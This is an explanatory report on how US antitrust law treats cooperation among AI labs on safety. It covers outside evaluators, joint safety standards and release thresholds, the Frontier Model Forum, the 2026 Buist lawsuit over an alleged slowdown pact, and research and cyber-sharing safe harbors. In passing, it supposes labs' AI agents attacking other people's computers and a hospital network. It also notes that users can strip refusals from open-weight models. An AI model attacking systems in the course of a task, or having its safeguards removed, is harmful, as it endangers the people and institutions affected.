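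The evaluator should publish its findings to everyone at once. The Supreme Court condemned the hardwood producers' exchange, whose reports went only to sellers, but upheld the flooring makers' exchange, whose statistics also reached buyers. Publication can still help sellers coordinate, as it did in the Danish concrete market, but it gives the exchange another use. The evaluator should also avoid telling all the labs how fast to go, because a court might compare it to the hardwood association's analyst, who warned members against overproduction. That will be uncomfortable for evaluators whose staff think AI is moving too fast.

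An auditor should assign a separate team to each lab, with a waiting period before anyone moves from one lab to another. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits access even within METR. A lab should not make the final decision on its own redactions. An outside lawyer bound to secrecy could decide whether a passage contains a trade secret, which would make the findings more credible without giving rivals the data.

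Finally, evaluators could check promises that each lab has made on its own, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. No lab would promise to stop because another had stopped or failed a test, so there would be no rim of agreement among the labs. Each lab could still read the findings and decide for itself whether to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The labs would lose the assurance of a binding pact, and an economist might still call the reports a facilitating practice. But the FTC would struggle to meet the *Ethyl* test if the labs had a legitimate reason for letting the evaluators in, as a lab would if its agents had recently attacked other people's computers.

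## Safety standards written by rivals

An outside evaluator needs a rule to check a lab against. If every lab writes its own, customers can't compare the results, and a model that fails one lab's tests might pass another's. Companies in older industries often solve this by writing a standard together. Manufacturers of boilers and electrical equipment have done so for decades, and courts have generally let them. This is the usual lawful way for rivals to agree on safety, and one antitrust expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought that a standard-setting organization might deal with AI safety within existing law. Courts have ruled against standards, though, when competitors rigged the outcome or when nobody could use a product without approval.

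### Why a standard is still an agreement

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes agreement on a product standard as "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Companies that agree wiring must survive a certain temperature have in effect agreed not to deal in wiring that melts below it. The opinion quotes a treatise on the harms a standard can cause. It might deprive some customers of a product they want, end competition over quality or shut out rival producers. It might also act as a facilitating practice by helping sellers monitor each other's prices, since discounts are easier to spot when everyone sells the same thing.

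A standard can also help competition. Few buyers can test a boiler valve themselves, so a reliable seal of approval lets them trust an unfamiliar maker. Defending a safety standard on this ground avoids the argument that lost in *Professional Engineers*, that competition is dangerous. The Court thought private safety standards could have significant benefits for competition if they rested on "objective expert judgments" and the procedures kept members with a commercial interest from biasing them. For this reason, most lower courts have judged product standards under the rule of reason.

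### Standards that shut out a rival

In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an antitrust claim by the maker of a gas heater. A trade association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. The company alleged that its competitors influenced the tests, that the tests were not objective, and that the association had wrongly refused it the seal. It also alleged that two gas distributors would not supply gas for its burners, so customers couldn't use them. The trial court dismissed the complaint, but the Supreme Court revived it.

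The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) involved a subtler abuse. The society, a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, publishes engineering codes that many governments have written into law. Hydrolevel sold a safety device for boilers and had won a customer from an established maker, McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. After he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, the company wrote to the society asking whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's met the code. The chairman drafted the reply, which in effect called Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and the society sent it on its own stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the letter to customers.

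The Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing, because the men had acted with its apparent authority. The Court reasoned that the society was best placed to stop people from abusing its reputation. If the society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its volunteers were doing.

*Allied Tube* was a dispute over the pipes that carry electrical wires through buildings. Nearly all of them were steel until Indian Head began selling plastic ones in 1980. It asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic pipes in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. A professional panel agreed, and the proposal went to a majority vote at the annual meeting. Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people, including the wife of a sales director, to join the association and vote no, and paid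 more than $100,000 of their expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

A jury found that Allied Tube, the largest steel producer in the market, had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. There was some scientific basis for concern that burning plastic pipe would give off toxic fumes. The jury still held the company liable for $3.8 million before trebling, because it had subverted the association's standard-setting process. The Supreme Court decided only that the company could not claim the immunity that protects lobbying, but the Court's reasoning makes sincerity a weak defense for a lab that helps vote a rival's model out of the market.

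The association approved the excluded plastic pipe for buildings under three stories in its 1984 code, but did not approve it for all buildings until the next edition, in 1987. A delay that long would span several generations of AI models.

### Refusals that the courts allowed

A company cannot win an antitrust case just by showing that its competitors excluded it. In 1978 a cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers expelled one of its members, Pacific Stationery, without an explanation or a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) that such an expulsion is not per se illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. Pacific had sales of about $7.6 million a year, and had received about $10,000 in rebates in its last year as a member. The missing hearing did not decide the case,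 because the fairness of the procedure does not determine whether an expulsion is an illegal boycott.

In *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), which the Fifth Circuit decided a week before *Allied Tube*, the standards body won outright. The institute licenses its monogram to makers of oil equipment that meets its standards. Consolidated made sucker rods, which drive the pump at the bottom of an oil well, by screwing separate ends onto a steel shaft. Its competitors forged each rod in one piece. Consolidated applied for the monogram in June 1981 and did not receive it until April 1983.

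The court held that even an unjustified refusal to certify a product does not by itself violate Section 1. Consolidated could sell its rods without the monogram, and sold nearly 12 million feet of them in 1981. Nobody stopped customers from using them, whereas distributors allegedly did so in *Radiant Burners*. The subcommittee that doubted the design consisted of oil companies that bought rods and had no reason to drive a supplier out of business. The judges also worried that if one mistaken refusal were enough, federal courts would have to review the decisions of every standards committee.

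Under these decisions, a standards body faces fairly little antitrust risk for adopting a mistaken standard, as long as buyers can ignore it. The risk is greater when the standard has the force of law, or when members refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't comply. *Allied Tube* notes that joint efforts to enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on its content.

The role of procedure is less clear, since the Court called it irrelevant in *Northwest* and relied on it heavily three years later. The two opinions are compatible if procedure counts mainly as evidence of whether a standard is about safety. A court has more reason to believe that it is when a balanced committee publishes its technical reasons, and less when competitors control the vote, as the steel companies did.

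### What Congress protected in 2004

*Hydrolevel* exposed nonprofit standards bodies to treble damages for what their volunteers did. In the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, Congress found that plaintiffs could name these bodies as codefendants in suits that would probably fail, and that the bodies could hardly afford to defend themselves. Congress worried that such suits would lead them to cut back their work.

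The Act covers organizations that develop voluntary consensus standards through an open and balanced process, with due process and a right of appeal. It borrows these requirements from a White House circular on how federal agencies should use private standards. The findings reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* set out what the circular's principles provide for:

- Everyone known to be affected receives notice and can take part.
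- No single group with a shared interest dominates the work.
- Essential information about proposed and final standards is readily available.
- The participants reach substantial agreement on every material point after considering all objections.
- Anyone can state a position, have it considered, and appeal against the result.

Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason, including in suits under similar state laws. If the body has notified the two federal antitrust agencies of the work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, with interest and legal costs. The Act does not make an unreasonable standard lawful.

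The companies that send employees to the meetings do not get these protections. The definition of a standards development organization excludes the parties participating in it, and the limit on damages does not change the liability of participants whose business is likely to benefit directly from the standard. The Act also leaves the existing antitrust treatment of participating parties unchanged. Suppose a body wrongly fails a small developer's model, the developer loses $10 million, and a court finds an antitrust violation. A body that had filed its notice would owe $10 million plus interest and costs, while the large labs whose employees decided the vote could owe $30 million.

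Congress made this distinction because it found that standards bodies "do not stand to benefit from any antitrust violations" in their work, whereas a company that keeps a rival's product out of a code gains sales. The Act protects the organization that hosts a safety standard but does little to reassure the labs, whose lawyers are the ones advising caution.

### Three standards that AI developers might write

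A standard for frontier AI could cover how to test a model, what a model must achieve before release, or how fast models may improve. The legal risk increases in that order because each kind of standard leaves the labs less to decide for themselves than the one before.

| Standard | What the labs fix together | What each lab still decides | Closest case | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
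| Common method for testing dangerous capabilities | How to measure | Whether and when to release, and how good the model is | *Consolidated* | Low |
| Threshold a model must meet before release | Which models are too dangerous to sell | How to meet the threshold, and how good the model is | *Allied Tube* | Moderate, and higher if the labs promise each other to comply |
| Cap on the rate of capability growth | How much better the next model may be | Little about how quickly to improve | *Professional Engineers* | High |

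A testing method might specify how to find out whether a model helps a novice culture a dangerous pathogen, including which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, and whom to compare the novice with, such as someone using only a search engine. A lab could fail the test and release the model anyway, though it would have to explain why. Customers would learn something they couldn't easily find out alone. Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, argues in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that common testing methods and shared categories for reporting incidents are ordinarily good for competition, and wants the agencies to promise not to challenge them.

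Common tests still carry some risk, because they also help rivals watch each other and a dominant lab could try to write them around its own design.

A release threshold uses the same tests but also sets which results are too dangerous, so it keeps some models off the market. The developers could defend it only if the line were based on the danger. If a threshold required a score that only two companies' models could reach, and nobody could explain why a slightly lower score was unsafe, a court would be suspicious. How the threshold took effect would also matter. If an independent body published it and each lab decided for itself whether to comply, the arrangement would resemble the petroleum institute's monogram. If the labs promised one another to comply, or if the big cloud companies agreed not to host models that failed, it would look more like *Radiant Burners*.

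A cap on growth could block a model that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose a standard limits improvement to 15 points a year on some index of general ability, and a lab builds a model that gains 20 points and passes every safety test. The lab could release the model under a threshold, but under the cap it would have to withhold it or make it worse, and customers would lose the improvement. Defenders of the cap would be arguing that competition on speed endangers safety, as the engineers argued about competition on price. Even Abbott's proposed safe harbor would exclude naked agreements on output.

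A cap also would not fit easily under the 2004 Act. A technical standard ordinarily specifies a product's design or performance, or a related management practice, and a limit on how much a company may improve each year specifies none of these. Even if a court accepted the cap as a standard, the Act would protect the body that wrote it, not the labs that followed it.

Egg producers have already been sued over a welfare standard that also limited supply. Their trade association, United Egg Producers, ran a certification program that required more cage space per hen, which reduced the number of hens a building could hold. Food companies alleged that the program was part of a scheme to reduce the supply of eggs. In 2023 a Chicago jury found against the producers, though a Philadelphia jury had earlier found for them in a related case. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the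 United States* in the Chicago case cites *Allied Tube* for the point that members of trade associations often have economic incentives to restrain competition. Labs that supported a cap would be suspected of the same motive.

Labs that want a slowdown could reduce the antitrust risk by supporting a threshold instead of a cap. Under this standard, a lab wouldn't use a new model to build its successor until the model passed specified alignment tests. Progress would slow whenever the tests were hard to pass, but the labs would still compete, because the first lab to pass could go ahead first.

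### Whether a voluntary standard can hold anyone back

A standard that labs are free to ignore is legally safer but restrains them less. In the two-lab example, a lab earned 15 if it raced while the other held back, and 10 if both held back. A voluntary standard doesn't change those numbers unless customers care about it.

Insurers and buyers sometimes enforce a standard themselves. When *Allied Tube* reached the Supreme Court, many insurers would not cover a building that departed from the electrical code, and many inspectors and contractors would not use products that fell outside it. If enough hospitals, banks and insurers each decided to avoid uncertified AI, a lab that raced alone might earn 9 instead of 15. It would then do better to comply, and no lab would need to threaten retaliation. Each customer would have to decide independently, because an agreement among customers to refuse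 uncertified models would be a boycott.

This works better for a safety threshold than for a cap on the pace of improvement. A hospital has its own reasons to want a model that has passed safety tests, but no obvious reason to refuse one for improving too quickly.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have a trade body that could draft standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the nonprofit Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to identify best practices for safety and support research. It has mostly published technical reports and briefs on subjects such as assessing dangerous capabilities. These are closer to a common testing method than to a threshold that anyone must meet.

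The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE 2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information that helps them detect distillation. The companies were reportedly still unsure how much they could lawfully share. Meserole, the Forum's director, described less cooperation in his testimony, but the same hesitation.

As a standards body, the Forum would lack the balance of interests that the 2004 Act requires, because its members are the leading sellers. Its founders opened it to organizations that develop and deploy frontier models and have shown a commitment to making them safe. That may be a sensible rule for a research group, but it leaves out customers, small developers and the people whom a disaster would harm. The Forum could draft technical proposals and hand them to a broader organization, which would qualify for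 protection if it followed the required process.

The members' size is also a difficulty. The agencies' 2000 guidelines, since withdrawn, had a safe harbor for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the affected markets. ICLE wants the agencies to restore it, but the leading labs would almost certainly exceed 20%. ICLE also asks the agencies to confirm favorable treatment for safety standards that are "open and nondiscriminatory", which would help the labs more. It quotes Anthropic as saying that greater clarity "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

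### Whether thresholds favor the biggest labs

Testing costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. If certifying a model costs $3 million, certification takes 0.03% of a large lab's $10 billion revenue but 20% of a start-up's $15 million. Large labs could therefore support a demanding threshold because they care about safety, because it would leave them with fewer competitors, or for both reasons.

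Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them, have a harder problem. OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can strip out its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A threshold that counted refusals or required monitoring of users would exclude nearly every capable open-weight model, whatever its developer did. Yet open-weight models may really be more dangerous. The plastic pipe makers were in much the same position. Their product was cheaper and perhaps better, and their competitors wanted it off the market, but there was a reasonable question about how dangerous it was in a fire.

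The fire association's eventual approach suggests a compromise. It first approved plastic for low buildings, where people could get out, and later for all buildings. An AI standard could likewise exempt models too weak to do much harm and keep its strictest requirements for those near the frontier. It could also limit what a user can make a model do after tampering with it, and apply the same limit to every developer. The developer of a closed model would then get credit for keeping its weights secure, and an open-weight model that never learned the dangerous material could pass.

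Supporters of industry standards reply that outside testing and open membership reduce the danger of capture. Both help, but the cases show how each can fail. The fire association was open to almost anyone, which let the steel companies bring in 230 extra votes. A standards body for AI would need to limit how many votes one industry could cast, and would probably have to pay for small developers to attend, since sending engineers to meetings is harder for a start-up than for Google. Outside testers can also have conflicts of interest. The problem in *Hydrolevel* was the subcommittee's interpretation of the code, which a competitor's executive helped shape, and AI evaluators will constantly have to interpret ambiguous results.

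Access to the tests might matter more than votes. A standards body can't publish its test questions about biological weapons, because they would be dangerous and labs could train their models to pass. If only members could take the tests, and customers insisted on a certificate, the members would control something their competitors needed. In that situation, *Northwest* would let a court treat exclusion as a boycott. Abbott would also deny a safe harbor to access rules that exclude rivals without a technical or investment-based reason. The body could avoid most of this risk by testing any developer's model on the same terms, for a fee that rises with the developer's revenue.

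Even then, a small developer whose model was wrongly failed would have little recourse in court. Under *Consolidated*, one wrong decision is not a violation, and a developer that could still sell without the certificate would struggle to prove anything more. Its best protection would be a quick appeal to people who don't work for its competitors. The 2004 Act requires an appeal process from any body that wants the Act's protection, but it sets no deadline for decisions, and the sucker-rod maker in *Consolidated* waited almost two years.

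## The 2026 lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693, is the first real test of how antitrust law treats slowdown pledges. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

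The plaintiffs make a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They allege that four direct competitors agreed to slow the improvement of their products, and that this restrains both output and quality. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Because they make no other claim, they lose if they cannot prove an agreement. An offer that no rival accepted might interest the FTC under Section 5, but it would not help these plaintiffs.

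The dispute is about who may decide to slow AI down. The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to the complaint as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Fortune reported that their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI could kill everyone but blames "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies for raising that danger.

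### The alleged sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | What the plaintiffs allege | How it helps their case |
|---|---|---|
| July | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Shows why a company would want its rivals to slow too |
| From July | Company representatives meet regularly in a working group | Shows an opportunity to agree |
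| September 12, morning | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for "industry-wide coordination" | The offer |
| September 12, about an hour later | Elon Musk of SpaceXAI reposts the proposal and writes, "Dario is right" | An acceptance |
| September 12, later | Altman writes, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and commits OpenAI to the first step of the plan | An acceptance |
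| September 12 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the essay the right path forward and links it to an industry standards body he proposed in July | An acceptance |
| September 14 | Altman says that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI will not wait for an antitrust exemption | Confirms the aim and suggests the companies knew the risk |
| September 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, says OpenAI has already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirms private cooperation |

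The July statement is probably the employees' open letter on pacing, which senior executives also signed. If so, the defendants will point out that the signers asked the US government for help and did not promise a slowdown.

### Offer, acceptance and confirmation in public

The complaint describes the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs had no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and relied on press reports and named executives' public statements.

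Most plaintiffs in conspiracy cases start with parallel behavior and argue that only a secret deal can explain it. The *Buist* plaintiffs start with the alleged deal, and by September 18 they had almost no parallel behavior to show. Starting with the deal could help them, because words of agreement are direct evidence, which needs no plus factors. But if a judge reads the replies as opinions, the plaintiffs have little other evidence. In the coal case, Judge Kernodle had several years of falling output and shareholder votes to consider as well as the climate pledges.

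According to Stan, the plaintiffs also present Amodei's request for a government waiver as proof that the companies knew their plan was coordination, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They add that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the companies to act.

Amodei's request for a waiver is weak evidence of an agreement, since cartels rarely ask the government in public for permission. He wanted the waiver to cover "certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that he thought some of them had yet to happen. Altman's remark about not waiting is also ambiguous. He had just welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, and when he said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", he could easily have meant letting in outside evaluators. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that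 the companies knew they were breaking the law, so the waiver request matters mainly as evidence of whether the companies had an agreement at all.

Lehane's statement is more awkward for the defendants because it means three rivals were already working together while Amodei was still asking the government to make such talks easier.

### What the companies agreed to, if anything

None of the defendants had responded in court by October 3, according to Levine, and none immediately commented when Huamani asked. Some of their likely arguments can still be inferred from the public record.

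The defendants will probably say that the replies contain no terms. Musk's three words could mean that Amodei was right about the danger, and Hassabis praised a general direction. Altman made the only definite commitment, and it covered the first step of Amodei's plan, under which each developer gives outside evaluators access. The limits on progress are in the second step, so a company that agrees to the first has not promised to reduce its output.

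The plaintiffs can answer that the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* did not exchange detailed promises either. Anyone who endorsed Amodei's plan also knew that its value depended on others joining. Altman also went beyond evaluators in his September 14 statement, saying that progress itself should be slower.

But the distributors imposed the letter's terms on theaters in four cities. Altman said what he thought should happen to AI progress, but not that OpenAI would delay a particular model or expected Google to do so. On the public statements alone, the defendants have the better argument.

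The working group's discussions could change that. If its members discussed how to test models for biological risks, the group would look like an ordinary technical collaboration. If they compared training schedules, or asked how long each company would wait if the others did, the September posts would look like the public part of a private deal. The plaintiffs do not know what the members discussed, and they need a judge to allow discovery to find out.

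### Whether there is a restraint yet

The plaintiffs describe slower improvement as a limit on output, which they hope a court will condemn per se. Their difficulty is that a cartel normally sets a price or a quota, whereas the September statements set no pace of development, no ceiling on computing power, no delay and no date. The defendants can say that the companies at most agreed to keep discussing safety standards, and courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason.

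The plaintiffs would then have to show market power and explain whether the market includes Meta and the Chinese developers, which they did not sue. If those companies' models are good substitutes for Claude or ChatGPT, subscribers who dislike a slowdown can switch to them. If the market consists only of the most capable models, the defendants' share is much larger.

A vague agreement can still be illegal. Companies that agree to raise prices "somewhat," for example, have fixed prices. A clear promise by each company to go slower than it otherwise would could be enough for an illegal agreement, even if it didn't specify how much slower. Such a promise would be much more specific than anything in Musk's post.

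### An injury from improvements that never came

Cartel plaintiffs usually point to a price increase, but here the subscription price stayed the same and the alleged loss is in what subscribers get for it. The companies sell their paid plans on access to their best models and regular improvements, so the plaintiffs argue that if the companies agree to slow those improvements, customers pay the same monthly fee for less. The plaintiffs call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

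The theory is economically sound, since a chocolate maker that shrinks its bars but still charges $2 has raised its price. The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay because of an antitrust violation are injured in their property, and the plaintiffs would extend that reasoning from price to quality. The defendants may reply that subscribers pay for access to today's models and were promised no rate of improvement. That would be a good defense to a breach of contract claim, but a cartel's customers usually get exactly what their contracts promise, and antitrust law compares what they got with what they would have gotten under competition.

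The subscribers also bought directly from the companies they are suing, unlike the electricity buyers in the coal case.

Timing is the plaintiffs' biggest problem, and Levine reports that they concede it. They say the companies formed the agreement in September 2026, and they sued six days after the essay. Developing a model takes months, so the agreement had not yet affected any product. The plaintiffs argue that it had already changed what the companies had reason to invest in and release. That may be so, but the Clayton Act gives damages only to people whom a violation has injured, and the changed incentives had not yet made any chatbot worse.

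The request for an injunction fits the facts better, because the same Act allows injunctions against "threatened loss or damage". The plaintiffs would still have to show that the threat is real. If they won, the court could forbid the companies to coordinate their pace, but it would be unlikely to order anyone to train a model faster, and each company could still decide on its own to slow down.

Anthropic, one of the four defendants, announced on November 30 that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. This gives the plaintiffs something more concrete, and they could ask the court to let them add the delay to their case as the first performance of the pact. Anthropic would answer that the delay does not depend on what OpenAI or Google does, and that a company carrying out a bargain would want its rivals to stop too. Anthropic's answer is more convincing unless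 the plaintiffs find evidence that Anthropic consulted the others first.

### Putting a number on the loss

Even if the plaintiffs proved a slowdown, someone would have to estimate how good the models would have been without it. Suppose an economist concludes that they would have gained 20 points on some index of ability over a year, but gained only 16. If the gap grew steadily, subscribers' models were on average 2 points behind. If customers pay $20 a month for a current model and $14 for one that scores 10 points lower, a point is worth 60 cents a month. Each subscriber has then lost $1.20 a month, or $14.40 over the year, and would get $43.20 after trebling.

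The defendants would dispute every step. Nobody can observe the 20 points, and a chip shortage or a failed training run could also slow progress. The $6 difference might reflect how many messages each plan allows. Anthropic could also cite METR's estimate that its models had been improving faster since October 2025. But most of that period came before the alleged pact, and a pact could reduce progress even while it was still speeding up.

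Courts are fairly lenient about proof of the amount of damages once plaintiffs have proved that they lost something. In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), the Supreme Court reasoned that a wrongdoer should bear the uncertainty that its own wrong created. Proving the loss itself is harder, and to win as a class, the subscribers would have to do it with evidence that covers millions of different customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to edit emails may not notice a better model, while a programmer may depend on one. Some subscribers might even prefer a safer product that improves more slowly, and would say that the pact benefited them.

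### SpaceXAI's thinner link

The case against SpaceXAI depends almost entirely on Musk's post. None of its executives signed the July statement that the plaintiffs describe, and Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners. The complaint as reported does not place SpaceXAI in the working group. The plaintiffs can argue that Musk knew the essay called for joint action and endorsed it within an hour, in front of his competitors. But people often agree with essays on social media, and a three-word post is weak evidence of a conspiracy that could make SpaceXAI liable for the damages caused by all its participants.

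If a judge dismissed SpaceXAI alone, the case against the other three could continue. Grok subscribers would have a harder time pursuing their claims, because they would have bought from a company outside the alleged pact. The pact would also be a little harder to believe, since SpaceXAI could take customers from the companies that slowed down.

### Where the case stands

By October 3, 2026, the plaintiffs had served all four defendants. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15, although parties often agree to later dates. No ruling or related suit seems to have made the news by early December. The first case conference, where the parties usually discuss a timetable, is scheduled for December 23 before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins. A magistrate judge can decide the whole case only if every party consents, so a district judge may end up ruling on any motion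 to dismiss.

A defendant whose terms of service require arbitration could also try to keep its own subscribers out of court. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), another California case, eleven ChatGPT subscribers blamed inflated prices on a deal between OpenAI and its cloud supplier. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a federal judge refused in September to send the subscribers' claims to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim. The refusal may not help the *Buist* plaintiffs much, because Microsoft doesn't sell ChatGPT subscriptions. The dismissal may not hurt them much either, because they allege a pact among rivals, which courts treat more severely than a deal between a company and its supplier.

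### What a ruling on a motion to dismiss would decide

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they make an illegal agreement plausible, as *Twombly* requires. If the judge denied the motion, the *Buist* plaintiffs could demand the working group's agendas, the companies' messages to one another and their internal plans for training and releases. The denial would not be a finding that a pact existed or harmed anyone, and the judge could decide later whether to apply the per se rule or the rule of reason. A settlement then could limit future safety cooperation even though no court had decided whether the earlier cooperation was legal.

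If the judge dismissed the case, the reason would matter more than the result. A finding that the September posts were only opinions would reassure executives who want to answer each other's essays, but it would offer little guidance on private working groups. A finding that the subscribers sued too early would leave open whether there was an agreement, and other subscribers could sue once a model arrived late. Judges also often let plaintiffs amend a complaint before dismissing it for good. Neither ruling would bind other district courts, the Justice Department or the FTC.

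## Protections that already exist, and what government involvement adds

The subscribers in *Buist* stress that no exemption or official order covered the four companies when they endorsed Amodei's essay. But American law already protects some cooperation between rivals, and labs that wanted to pause together could try to use one of these protections.

| Protection | What companies get | Status on December 5, 2026 |
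|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | In force, with no expiry date |
| Justice Department business review letter | The department's present intention to sue or not | Available on request |
| FTC advisory opinion | The view of the commissioners or their staff | Available on request |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats | In force, but expires on December 11 |
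| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defense for agreements that the President starts and the government supervises | In force, with no expiry date |

### Joint research

U.S. law has given joint research special antitrust protection since 1984. The current law, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, covers ventures for analysis, experiments, testing and the exchange of research findings, among other things. It would probably cover the evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, as well as a shared set of tests for biological risk.

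Members of such a venture get the protections that the 2004 Act gives standards bodies. Courts apply the rule of reason, and the members avoid triple damages if they notify both federal antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement. In the earlier example of ten million subscribers, the labs would owe about $240 million instead of $720 million. The notice should not help a plaintiff prove a conspiracy, because the Act makes it admissible only to show that the venture qualifies for the limit on damages.

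A pause fits badly, because the Act's definition of a joint venture leaves out most of what a pause would involve:

- A halt to training restricts the members' other research and development.
- A delay in releasing models restricts the supply of a member's products.
- A cap on the computing power that labs use to serve customers restricts production outside the venture.
- Reports on that use would exchange production information, which the Act protects only if the venture reasonably needs it.

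The exclusion for other research does not apply to limits reasonably required to stop a member from misusing the venture's results or another member's secrets. If Google's staff had studied an unreleased OpenAI model, for example, the two companies could agree to keep those people off competing projects for a few months. A pause to give safety research time to catch up would not fit this exception, because it does not protect anyone's secrets.

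The Act is stricter on this point than the ordinary law of ancillary restraints. Under *Polk Bros.*, labs might lawfully agree to hold back a model until they finished their shared tests on it, because the project might need that promise. The Act's protection excludes limits on a member's products even when the project needs them. The labs could still argue for the rule of reason, but they would face triple damages if they lost. The Act would still protect their joint testing.

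### Asking the agencies first

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a plan it has not yet started. The company describes the plan in writing and supplies any documents the department requests, and the department states whether it presently intends to challenge the plan. The department publishes the request and its answer. It can still sue later, but according to its regulations it has never brought a criminal case against a company that had received a favorable letter after full disclosure.

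The FTC gives advisory opinions on questions that are new or of significant public interest. If the commissioners issue an opinion and later withdraw it, they will not act against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped the conduct promptly when told to. An opinion from the FTC's staff does not bind the commissioners. Neither agency's answer binds the other, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, so a favorable letter would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

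The department's view can also change. In 2015 it sent the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, a favorable letter about its patent policy. In 2020, under a different president, the department wrote again to say that people had misread the letter as an endorsement and that parts of its analysis were out of date.

These procedures work better for shared testing than for a pause in training. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share cybersecurity information, and labs could expect a similar answer if they asked to share testing methods. A request to approve a year-long halt in training would probably fail, and the published refusal would help anyone who later sued the labs.

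The agencies usually take months to answer, which is too slow for a lab that discovers a dangerous capability and wants its rivals to stop within days. They can work faster, and in March 2020 they promised to answer requests about public health projects during the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Labs could also ask in advance about a standing protocol, such as a 14-day hold on similar models after one model fails a test.

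### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats and defenses against them, and help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate those threats, without violating antitrust law. If a lab's agents broke into a hospital's network, the lab could tell its rivals which weaknesses the agents had used and how to detect similar attacks.

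The law would not cover test results showing that a model can help make a biological weapon, because they are not information about a cyber threat. By its terms, the law also does not authorize competitors to exchange information about future competitive plans, which would include most training schedules. A lab might argue that pausing a model capable of hacking mitigates a cyber threat, but that would stretch a law about sharing information to cover an agreement on output, and the argument would fail for any pause with other aims.

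The law's future is also uncertain. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Thirty-five business groups have asked for ten more years, partly because AI now finds and exploits software flaws so quickly (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House put a ten-year extension in its annual defense bill, but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on a federal cybersecurity agency that he accuses of threatening free speech. Companies would keep the protection for information they exchanged before a lapse, but the law is due to expire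 in six days, so a lawyer could hardly base a permanent program on it.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

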